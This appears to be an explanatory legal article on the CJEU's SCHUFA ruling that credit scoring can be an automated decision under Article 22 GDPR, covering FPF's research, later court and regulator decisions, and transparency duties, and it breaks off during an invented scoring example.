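# Katerina Demetzou and the Future of Privacy Forum on the SCHUFA judgment and automated credit scoring

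## Who Demetzou is, and what FPF argued about automated decisions before the ruling

On 7 December 2023 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. This applies when a third party such as a bank "draws strongly" on the score to make, perform or end a contract with the person scored, according to the operative part of the judgment as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons.

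The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) defines a credit score as a probability value for a person's ability to meet future payment commitments. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that holds information on almost 70 million people, according to Clark and Grentzenberg (2023). After the ruling, the duties that come with automated decisions can fall on the agency that computed the score, as well as on the bank that refused the loan. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), called the ruling ground-breaking for AI-based decisions also.

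Katerina Demetzou is a legal researcher. She and two colleagues at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that works on data policy, had studied automated decisions well before the Court ruled. They argued that data protection law already governs these decisions, including many that fall outside Article 22.

### Demetzou and the Future of Privacy Forum

Demetzou began doctoral research at Radboud University in the Netherlands in 2016, under the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's profile *Katerina Demetzou*, her research is on the legal meaning of "high risk" in Article 35 of the GDPR. Under that article, the controller (the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data) must assess the dangers of a planned use beforehand if it is likely to put people at high risk. Radboud University announced that she would defend her thesis,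 *Risk to a Right under the GDPR*, on 2 March 2026.

Demetzou was a policy fellow at FPF in July 2021, a policy counsel a year later and senior counsel for global privacy by June 2023. FPF now describes Demetzou in the past tense, as an affiliated researcher. In July 2022, Demetzou spoke in Rio de Janeiro about the conflict between transparency and trade secrets, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF at CPDP LatAm 2022* (2022). In March 2023, Demetzou discussed Article 22 on a podcast by Tiani (2023), *a comparative research on ADM with FPF*. There is no known statement by Demetzou on the judgment itself. The record consists of an article with two co-authors, work on conformity assessment under the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI systems), and commentary by FPF colleagues.

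FPF gets its money largely from the organisations whose conduct it studies. Its leaflet *FPF Membership* (2023) put the number of member companies and foundations at more than 200. According to FPF's price list, $25,000 buys a seat on the advisory board, and $50,000 adds periodic consultation with staff on internal programmes or product reviews. Supporters who give $100,000 or more also receive in-person management briefings and strategic guidance from FPF's leaders. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) denied being "the policy voice of any group of companies" and claimed complete control over the content of its reports.

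The funding matters when reading FPF's work on automated decisions, because a company that hopes to avoid new legislation would welcome the claim that existing law already covers the field. But the claim is also inconvenient for such a company, because it implies that businesses already owe strict duties for systems they run today. FPF's case summaries name several well-known firms that regulators or courts found in breach.

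### What Article 22 covers

The rule predates the current interest in AI. EU lawmakers included a version of it in the 1995 Data Protection Directive at France's insistence, modelling it on earlier French law (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, 2022).

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives a person "the right not to be subject to" a decision that meets three conditions. The first is that it must count as a decision. The SCHUFA case depended on this condition, because an agency that sends a bank a score can argue that the bank makes the decision.

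The decision must also rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or behaviour. A system remains under the rule if an employee simply approves whatever the software proposes. In *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, a set of slides on their research at FPF, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna summarised how authorities test for real human involvement. Authorities look at whether the employee has the authority and competence to change the outcome, at internal procedures, and at whether staff have learned what to consider beyond the software's recommendation.

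Finally, the decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found that authorities judge other effects case by case, asking how long they last, whether the person loses income and whether the system used sensitive data or inferences. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers.

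A controller may still take an Article 22 decision, meaning one that meets all three conditions, under one of three exceptions in Article 22(2):

- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable protections;
- the person has given explicit consent, which authorities expect in a more formal shape than ordinary consent, such as a signed statement.

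Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the controller to let the person, at a minimum, obtain human intervention, express their view, and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide the safeguards. Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as health data, requiring explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, as well as suitable safeguards.

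Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22(1) creates a right that a person has to invoke or a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. The words "shall have the right" suggest a right to be invoked, like the right to object to direct marketing. Most scholars, and the Article 29 Working Party (the joint body of EU data protection authorities at the time), read it as a prohibition.

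Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right makes a large practical difference, as Thouvenin and colleagues explain. If it is a prohibition, a lender needs one of the three exceptions before it automates its decisions, and a regulator can fine it for lacking one even if no applicant was harmed. If it is only a right, the lender may automate freely, provided it can make the decision another way when an applicant with a valid claim demands it. The lender then breaks the law only if it refuses that demand.

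Those who read Article 22 as a prohibition pointed out that the European Parliament's version had contained a right to "object" to profiling, and that the final text dropped the verb. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts had also called Article 22 a prohibition, though Thouvenin and colleagues complained that none of them explained why. They favoured reading it as a right because of its purpose and its connection with the AI Act, which was then still a draft.

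Mike (2026) writes in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the SCHUFA judgment settled the debate in favour of a prohibition in principle. Mike also gives the best practical reason for that result, which is that if people had to learn of an automated decision and then object, the burden would fall on those least able to carry it. FPF's researchers did not have to change their position, since Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's slides already referred to "the ADM (automated decision-making) prohibition".

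### The case-law study of May 2022

The slides came out of a larger project. In May 2022 FPF published *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a study by Sebastião Barros Vale, then a policy counsel at FPF, and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna. Zanfir-Fortuna had earlier worked for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and is now FPF's vice president for global policy, according to its page *Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna*. Demetzou was not an author of the study.

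Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed how courts and data protection authorities had applied the rules on automated decisions up to April 2022. Their overview, which ComplexDiscovery reprinted in *Serving Mankind?* (2022), covers 19 court rulings and over 50 enforcement decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from 18 European Economic Area states, the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Authorities had rarely enforced the rule under the 1995 directive, and cases increased only after the GDPR began to apply in 2018.

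The main thesis is that the GDPR's protections "go significantly beyond Article 22", as the Future of Privacy Forum put it in its launch post, *FPF Report*. Even if a system doesn't meet the three conditions for Article 22 to apply, its controller still needs a lawful ground for using the data. The controller must also respect fairness, accuracy and data minimisation, inform people, and in some cases assess the risks in advance. In support, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna cited cases in which an authority or court stopped a system without asking whether Article 22 applied.

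Two of their examples illustrate this. In February 2020, an administrative court in Marseille annulled a plan to test facial recognition at the gates of two French schools. The court held that the pupils had not freely given their consent and that the schools could have checked badges instead. The Dutch data protection authority found that a government system for detecting benefit fraud breached the principle of fairness because it took into account whether applicants for childcare benefits had dual nationality.

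This is good evidence that regulators can act against harmful systems by other routes, but weaker evidence about credit scoring. The Marseille case depended on the GDPR's special protection for biometric data, which does not cover ordinary records of debts and payments. In another of the study's cases, a Bologna court ruled in December 2020 against the algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders, but the court relied on Italian labour and anti-discrimination law and reached no direct conclusion on Article 22. Published decisions also come mostly from disputes that somebody pursued to the end, so they do not show how many people met an unfair system and got no help.

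The study's chapter *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios* recorded open disagreement about credit scoring. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2014, before the GDPR, that a score is not an automated decision if it only gives a human a basis for the final decision. The Finnish authority reached the opposite conclusion on a related question in April 2019, when it treated the lender Svea Ekonomi's automatic exclusion of applicants above a certain age as an Article 22 decision. It added that the contract exception could not justify a decision that ignored the applicant's financial position, since age alone does not show whether someone can pay.

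The same chapter described the SCHUFA referral while it was pending before the CJEU. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna wrote that the referring court, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, seemed to regard the score itself as more than profiling because it decisively influences what the bank does next. They reported this as the German court's preliminary view and described practice across Europe as divided. The study identified the issue the CJEU would settle nineteen months later, but did not predict the outcome.

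### "The thin red line"

Demetzou's part in the argument began with a panel at a Latin American data protection conference in July 2021. Demetzou's report on the panel, *At the intersection of AI and data protection law*, also published by the Future of Privacy Forum, gives early results from a comparison of seven jurisdictions: the EU, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, China and India. The Chinese and Indian laws were still bills at the time.

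All seven laws and bills defined "personal data" and "processing" so broadly that they covered a computer sorting people by their data, even where no clause mentioned automated decisions. Only four of the seven (the EU, Brazil, South Africa and China) had such a clause. But all seven contained transparency rights or duties, and most had a principle of fairness or something close to it, such as Brazil's principle of non-discrimination. Demetzou's report concluded that automated processing "is not unregulated", and that lawmakers should work out what existing law does before deciding which gap an AI law has to fill.

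The panel also discussed recent European cases. In one, a Dutch court found that the ride-hailing company Ola's practice of automatically withholding money from drivers as a penalty met all the conditions of Article 22. In another, the delivery firm Foodinho's profiles were too inaccurate for how heavily its system relied on them.

Demetzou, Zanfir-Fortuna and Vale (2023) developed the argument in *The thin red line*, which appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review* in July 2023, five months before the judgment. The conference had accepted the paper a year earlier after double-blind peer review. The paper now compared the EU with Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, China and South Africa. In June 2023, the paper won the Council of Europe's Stefano Rodotà award for the best academic article on data protection.

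The Future of Privacy Forum's award notice, *FPF Paper, "The Thin Red Line …"* (2023), summarizes the article's argument in two parts. The first examines how European data protection authorities enforced the GDPR against automated decision-making. When a system did not meet Article 22's high threshold, usually because a human was involved in the decision, authorities still applied other principles, rights and obligations to protect the people affected. The second part covers the six other countries. All except Colombia have a specific provision on automated decisions, and Colombia's general law is broad enough to cover automated processing. All the laws compared have strong transparency and fairness requirements.

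For the debate on the AI Act, the three authors concluded from this that the GDPR already applies wherever an AI system processes personal data, and that authorities can enforce it. When the award came, Zanfir-Fortuna went further than FPF's summary of the joint article, calling existing duties "more pressing than possible future AI legislation" because they already bind today's systems.

The argument has an important limit for credit scores. The GDPR's general principles can make a scoring system unlawful and force a controller to disclose what it does. But if a rejected applicant's score falls outside Article 22, those principles do not give the applicant the specific rights in Article 22(3) to have a person at the agency review the case and to contest the result.

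## When a credit score counts as a decision, and what that means for AI profiling

### The case and the Court's reasoning

The dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score, 85.96% according to Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and outlined its method in general terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

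In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse. The authority rejected the complaint in June 2020 because it found no evidence that SCHUFA had broken section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), Germany's rule on scoring. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in October 2021.

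In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU followed the three conditions of Article 22(1) of the GDPR. The GDPR does not define "decision", so the court relied on context. Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and the GDPR's preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The court concluded in paragraph 46 that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

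The Court easily found that the score was automated, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA's work is profiling and SCHUFA's computers produce the score (paragraph 47). It applied the automation requirement to the making of the score, not to the refusal of the loan, so a bank employee who reads the file does not make the score any less automated. The employee matters only at the next step, where the Court asked how far the bank relied on the score.

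On that point the Court adopted the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the consumer's score is too low (paragraph 48). It concluded that the score therefore affects the person significantly and that, because the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it is itself a decision (paragraphs 49 and 50). Genicot finds the order of the argument curious, because the Court considered whether the score determines the outcome of the application under effects, when that question is really about whether the score is a decision.

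The Court then checked this result against the purpose of Article 22. In paragraph 52 it described the article as a prohibition in principle. In paragraphs 61 to 63 it considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe that explanation, but it generally does not have the information needed to give it. OQ had already faced the first part of this problem when SCHUFA said that its customers make the decisions.

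An agency therefore may not produce such a score unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applies and the agency provides the required safeguards (paragraph 64). The argument about the gap in protection supports this conclusion less directly than it supports a right to an explanation, because a legislature could require agencies to explain their scores without prohibiting them from scoring. But the Court had to apply the GDPR as it stands, and there the right to an explanation of the logic depends on there being an automated decision.

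### How the ruling compares with FPF's view

In its 2022 blog post *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, the Future of Privacy Forum observed that courts and authorities had "generally not considered" predictions and recommendations to be fully automated decisions. This was a fair description of practice at the time, and it fits the 2014 German ruling that a score only prepares a human decision. Since the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, it no longer holds for a prediction that the recipient routinely follows.

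Future of Privacy Forum also warned in the same post that a human with the power to decide does not necessarily take a system outside Article 22, and that warning has held up better. It cited cases about a Portuguese university's exam-monitoring software, Dutch gun-licence applicants and Austrian jobseekers. FPF was writing about whether an organisation's own staff exercised real judgment. The CJEU extended the inquiry to a separate company that supplies the credit score.

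According to a paraphrase on Mondaq, a website that carries legal commentary, Zanfir-Fortuna pointed to the GDPR's prohibition on automated decisions and said the ruling removes organisations' "legitimate interest" as a lawful basis for scoring with personal data.

The comment on legitimate interest is too broad if it refers to all scoring. Article 6 of the GDPR allows some uses of data where a company's legitimate interests outweigh those of the person concerned, and in paragraph 69 the CJEU named this among the grounds likely to be relevant in a case like SCHUFA's. But legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), so an agency whose score counts as a decision cannot rely on it alone, which may well be all Zanfir-Fortuna meant.

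### What "draws strongly" covers

The Court set no threshold for how much reliance is enough. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets the test, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks do this. The lender still meets the test if it turns down an applicant who has a high score but no income, since paragraph 48 concerns only what happens when the score is too low.

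A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores can overstate the score's influence. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 such applicants. If it would have refused 90 of them anyway because they earn too little, the score changed the outcome for only five. The Court did not ask for this comparison. To make it, a regulator would need the lender's records, which neither the applicant nor the agency normally has.

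The ruling is harder to apply when a lender weighs the score among many factors. *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), argues that the ruling should not apply if the lender gives the score only moderate weight, especially if a competent employee can overturn the recommendation. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, and the firm and more than 85 member companies fund it. CIPL concedes that the meaning of "moderate weight" needs clarifying, and that it is not uncommon for financial institutions to initially deny a loan solely because of a low score.

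Counting the factors a lender considers is a poor test of whether it draws strongly on a credit score. A lender might consider ten factors, but only for applicants whose score passes a minimum. For everyone below the minimum, the score is the only factor. So the same lender draws strongly on the score for some applicants and perhaps not for others.

The test also applies outside credit, for example to an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Suppose 500 people apply for a post and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications at the top of the list. The employer rejected the other 480 based on the ranking alone, so it drew strongly on the ranking in deciding not to offer them a contract. If the recruiter reads all 500 applications and often departs from the ranking, the ranking is closer to advice.

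It also matters who runs the tool. If an outside firm scores applicants as a controller in its own right, the firm, the employer and the applicant are in much the same position as SCHUFA, the bank and OQ. If the employer runs the software itself, there is no second controller, and the question is the usual one of whether the employer's own rejection was solely automated.

On the day of the ruling, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, whose office had no part in OQ's case, gave two examples of such tools: AI that pre-sorts applications, and AI that tells medical institutions which patients would suit a study. If the AI developed its own criteria and people can hardly understand them, the authority regards its results as very similar to a SCHUFA score, even though they look like mere suggestions. The person who makes the final decision must then have the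 expertise and time to question the proposal, and must be able to override it. Otherwise the organisation may use the tool only under the exceptions in Article 22.

This regulator's reading goes further than the Court did. The Court's answer in paragraph 73 concerns credit information agencies and third parties that enter into, perform or end contracts. It sets no standard for human review, and the test does not depend on opacity, so a simple formula that anyone could understand would also count if banks followed its results. Still, the Court's reasons in paragraphs 44 to 46 for reading "decision" broadly do not depend on credit, and the GDPR's preamble mentions online recruiting without human intervention alongside online credit applications.

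A French example is further from the facts of the SCHUFA case. According to Mondaq, the national family allowance fund, CNAF, uses an algorithm to score 13.8 million households a month for possible fraud and starts home inspections based on the scores. Bastien Le Querrec of the advocacy group La Quadrature du Net suggested that the ruling should cover such scoring unless French law specifically authorises it. CNAF does the scoring itself, and no contract is involved. A high score also leads first to an inspection rather than a loss of benefits, so a court would have to decide whether an inspection affects a household as seriously as a refused loan.

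### Who should answer for the score

Under the test, the legal status of a score depends on how somebody else uses it. Genicot, who welcomes the ruling, sees a practical difficulty. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion but not when another treats it as one element among several. Yet the agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know who will use the score or how.

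The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) argues on behalf of scorers that financial regulators do not let banks outsource their legal responsibilities, so a bank remains responsible for its lending decisions whatever a supplier tells it. Agencies typically require in their contracts that lenders not rely on the score alone. Some lenders set the risk parameters that the agency uses, and some buy scores from several agencies, which weakens the case for treating any one agency as the decision-maker. CIPL also fears that a broad reading would cover fraud detection and identity checks, where speed protects customers, and would make lenders more cautious about people who most need credit. It would limit the ruling to credit scoring on similar facts.

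A company in an Austrian case put the complaint more bluntly. It asked the supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), whether a duty to explain must relate to a concrete decision, or whether it was enough that the company might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have encouraged one. In its answer, the court returned to the SCHUFA test, under which the special right to an explanation applies only if there is an Article 22 decision.

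The scorers' argument does not close the gap in protection that the CJEU described in paragraph 63. CIPL argues that the bank is responsible, but it also lists among the judgment's key points that SCHUFA is better placed to explain the score, and holding the bank responsible does not solve this problem. A contract clause telling lenders not to rely on the score alone also does little for an applicant if the lenders ignore it. Agencies do have some power here, because they choose their customers. They can ask how a customer uses the scores and make honest answers a condition of supply.

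Uncertainty about the agency's duties remains a fair objection, but it could be met by treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever its later use, as Genicot suggests. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of who uses the score. A rule that doesn't depend on how a score is used would be much easier to apply. It would also cover scores that no lender takes seriously, and Article 22 would prohibit them unless an exception applied. The US act contains no such prohibition.

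### German courts and the new scoring law

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 BDSG could serve as the national law that authorises scoring under Article 22(2)(b). The Wiesbaden judges doubted that it could, because section 31 regulated the "use" of a probability value and not its creation. The CJEU added that if section 31 did not qualify, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and automatically breaching the prohibition (paragraph 71). Member states may not use such a law to fix in advance the balance between the interests of companies and individuals (paragraph 70).

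According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the consequence for OQ is a claim against SCHUFA for meaningful information about the logic involved and the effects of the processing. A right to that information does not establish whether SCHUFA was allowed to calculate the score.

Other German courts soon faced that question. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that in March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg ruled an earlier SCHUFA scoring system unlawful. The regional court in Bremen awarded €1,000 in damages to a man whose score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance. Logan quotes the consumer lawyer Christian Solmecke, who saw "a clear direction" in these rulings against SCHUFA's practices.

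German courts disagreed about what a claimant had to prove. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a company which pays for an agency's scores relies heavily on them, unless the agency shows otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Three months later, the Munich appeal court refused to order an agency to stop scoring because the claimant had not set out a concrete decision based at least chiefly on the score (OLG München, 2025). In its view, Article 22 does not protect people against the mere creation of a probability value.

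The appeal court in Bamberg took a still narrower line in January 2026. According to the headnote of OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a claim requires that the automated decision take legal effect directly, with no third party stepping in to exercise its own responsibility. If this means that any formal decision by a bank defeats the claim, it is hard to reconcile with the CJEU, which had rejected the idea that a score is only a preparatory act whenever a bank makes the final decision. The two rulings are consistent only if "its own responsibility" refers to a bank that actually makes up its own mind.

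On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as reported in ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). For the time being, SCHUFA does not have to provide the additional information the claimants wanted, according to Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026). But the court also made it easier to prove that a company relied on a score. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company rejects the person shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason (Hubrig, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026).

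This partly answers the objection about conduct the scorer does not control. An applicant cannot see a bank's internal files, and SCHUFA may not be able to either, so someone has to bear the risk that nobody can reconstruct the decision. The Federal Court of Justice has placed that risk on the agency, which at least has a business relationship with the bank. Hubrig still considers the rulings a setback, because people must suffer a concrete disadvantage before they can demand the deeper explanation.

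Meanwhile, the German legislature had replaced section 31 with a new section 37a BDSG, which came into force on 20 November 2026. Six days later, the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, published *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). The authorities read section 37a as an exception to the prohibition in Article 22(1), whereas it was never clear that section 31 was one. Agencies still need a separate legal ground under Article 6 to use the data.

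The new section also limits what may go into a score. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, gender, name, account movements and address data as barred. Section 31 had allowed address data as long as the score did not rest on it alone.

The limits in section 37a may matter even where Article 22 does not apply. If an agency relies on legitimate interests to justify its scoring, the Datenschutzkonferenz expects it to take account of the value judgments behind section 37a, whether or not the score is used for an automated decision. An agency could then not avoid these limits simply by showing that its customers hardly rely on its scores. Courts have yet to test whether section 37a contains the safeguards that Article 22(2)(b) requires. The CJEU said these must include human intervention and a way to challenge the result.

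### The Austrian decision on KSV1870

Austria's data protection authority applied the ruling to a complete transaction in September 2025. The privacy group noyb had filed the complaint in August 2024 against the credit agency KSV1870 and the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). A consumer had applied online for an energy contract. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection.

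The authority held that both the supplier and KSV1870 had taken automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier's automated check was necessary for entering into the contract, so the supplier could rely on the contract exception. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no statutory authorisation and no explicit consent, so no exception applied. The authority therefore prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores on this consumer for use in automated decisions, unless the consumer agrees. It also found that both companies had breached their transparency duties.

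The outcome depends on whether the contract must be with the agency itself. Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which could be read to include the supplier's contract even when the agency takes the decision. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership appears to assume a similar reading when it suggests that an agency's customers can invoke the exception for their own contracts with the person scored. On the Austrian authority's stricter view, an agency that deals only with businesses will almost never qualify, so it has to obtain consent or wait for a law such as section 37a. The order protects only the one complainant.

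### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would list the situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right "not to be subject to" them. It would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would gain most from this, because they would no longer lose the contract exception merely because an employee was available. The proposal would not change the meaning of "decision", so the "draws strongly" test would remain.

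The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the change. It had not replaced the existing rule by 26 November 2026, when the Datenschutzkonferenz still described Article 22(1) as a prohibition and used the current exceptions as the basis for its guidance on section 37a.

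## What a scored person must be told

### Notice in advance and explanation on request

An agency whose score counts as an Article 22 decision must explain that score. Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) of the GDPR require a controller to tell people that it takes automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", whether or not they ask. Article 13 covers data the controller collects directly from the person, while Article 14 covers data from other sources, which supply most of a credit agency's data. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person request the same information.

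The three provisions are worded almost identically, but the Future of Privacy Forum's 2022 post on the AI Act found that authorities and courts treated them as two separate duties. The advance notice describes how the system works in general and what consequences it can have, but does not cover any particular decision. A person who makes an access request under Article 15(1)(h) can also demand an explanation of their own result.

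FPF's post supported this with two Austrian decisions and one from Iceland, all about credit or marketing scores. It reported that the authorities had ordered the controllers to disclose the input variables, their effect on the score, and why the person had received that score.

This is not quite right for Iceland. According to FPF's own case-law chapter, *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios*, the Icelandic authority found in September 2020 that the agency Creditinfo had complied. Creditinfo had emailed the complainant the factors that lowered his rating, including recent entries in the default register and his stake in a company also listed there. The case still supports FPF's distinction, because the authority judged the answer by how well it explained his individual score. It also suggests that a short, plain answer can be enough.

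Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna called one of the Austrian decisions "an important outlier" because it gave a person the right to know how a company had calculated a marketing score. Most authorities and courts limited the right to Article 22 decisions. The Austrian decision relied on the words "at least in those cases" in the GDPR, which can be read as setting a minimum. Austria's supreme administrative court has since sided with the majority.

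The right depends on Article 22, so the SCHUFA judgment also placed the duty to explain the score on the agency, which has the information that banks usually lack. In paragraph 56, the CJEU (2023) listed both the notice duties and the right of access among the consequences of an automated decision, so an agency has to inform people in advance as well as answer their requests.

The lender may still owe an explanation of its own. Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) point out in *Explaining credit scores* that a refusal can involve two automated decisions, one that calculates the score and one that rejects everyone below a certain minimum. The agency can explain the first, but only the lender is certain to know the minimum. In the KSV1870 case, noyb (2025) reports, the Austrian authority required both the agency and the energy supplier to explain their decisions.

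### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) is the main authority on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told CK. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h). The agency had told CK little more than that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

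The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then turned to Vienna's administrative court, which saw clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, but she had been refused based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

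The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

The CJEU found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and its result, but did not adopt the expert's list. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. "Actually applied" mattered for CK because a clear account of the wrong calculation would not have helped her. If the phone operator received a different profile from the one CK saw, she is entitled to the operator's version, and the agency must explain how it produced that version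 (paragraphs 64 and 65).

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision under Article 22(3), so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough (paragraph 59). The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), how the controller used them. The controller has this duty even if the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different (paragraph 62).

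Regulators applied the ruling quickly. Twelve days later, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers that a general description of the method would probably not suffice. The answer has to address the individual's own case. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Hamburg's authority objected when a company that had rejected applications without human involvement answered questions about the logic with boilerplate. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court rejected another company's claim that it made no automated decisions, and ordered it to explain the procedures and principles it actually applied.

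In their May 2022 slides for FPF, Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna noted the Vienna court's questions about what counts as meaningful information and whether a controller can invoke trade secrets. Since the judgment in that case, FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a post on social scoring, has covered it in a brief passage. It says the ruling clarified the law on profiling and scoring, and that the information owed includes the procedures and principles used to generate a score. The passage does not discuss trade secrets or how detailed the explanation must be.

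The judgment mostly supports FPF's earlier distinction between notice and explanation, because a person can contest a result only if they know how the agency reached it. However, the Court also said that the right of access "forms a whole" with the notice duties. The judgment sets a higher standard than one phrase in FPF's 2022 study. The overview that ComplexDiscovery reprinted describes a right to a "high-level explanation" of the parameters behind a decision. An agency that took this to mean a general description of its model would now be giving people too little information.

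### Who decides on trade secrets

The GDPR's preamble says that the right of access should not harm trade secrets, but that protecting them should not lead to a refusal of all information. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both cited secrecy as a reason for making only general remarks.

Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a controller that believes an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. As in the SCHUFA judgment, a state cannot fix the outcome of that weighing in advance, so the CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Datenschutzbehörde has warned companies that it can fine them for failing to answer a request or to cooperate with the authority.

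This takes the final decision away from the company, but it can be slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian court and the CJEU's ruling. *Dun & Bradstreet*, a legal article on the case, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because the Court excluded in-depth technical information and added a burdensome balancing procedure.

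### An invented example

Suppose an agency scores people from 0 to 100 on three factors. It gives 50 points for no missed payments, 20 for one and none for more. An oldest credit account of over five years earns 30 points, one of two to five years earns 15, and a newer one earns nothing. Up to one credit application in the past year earns 20 points, two or three earn 10, and four or more earn nothing. A phone company rejects anyone below 60. One applicant has this record:

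| Factor | Applicant's record | Points received | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | One | 20 | 50 |
| Oldest credit account | Six years | 30 | 30 |
| Credit applications in the past year | Four | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | 50 | 100 |

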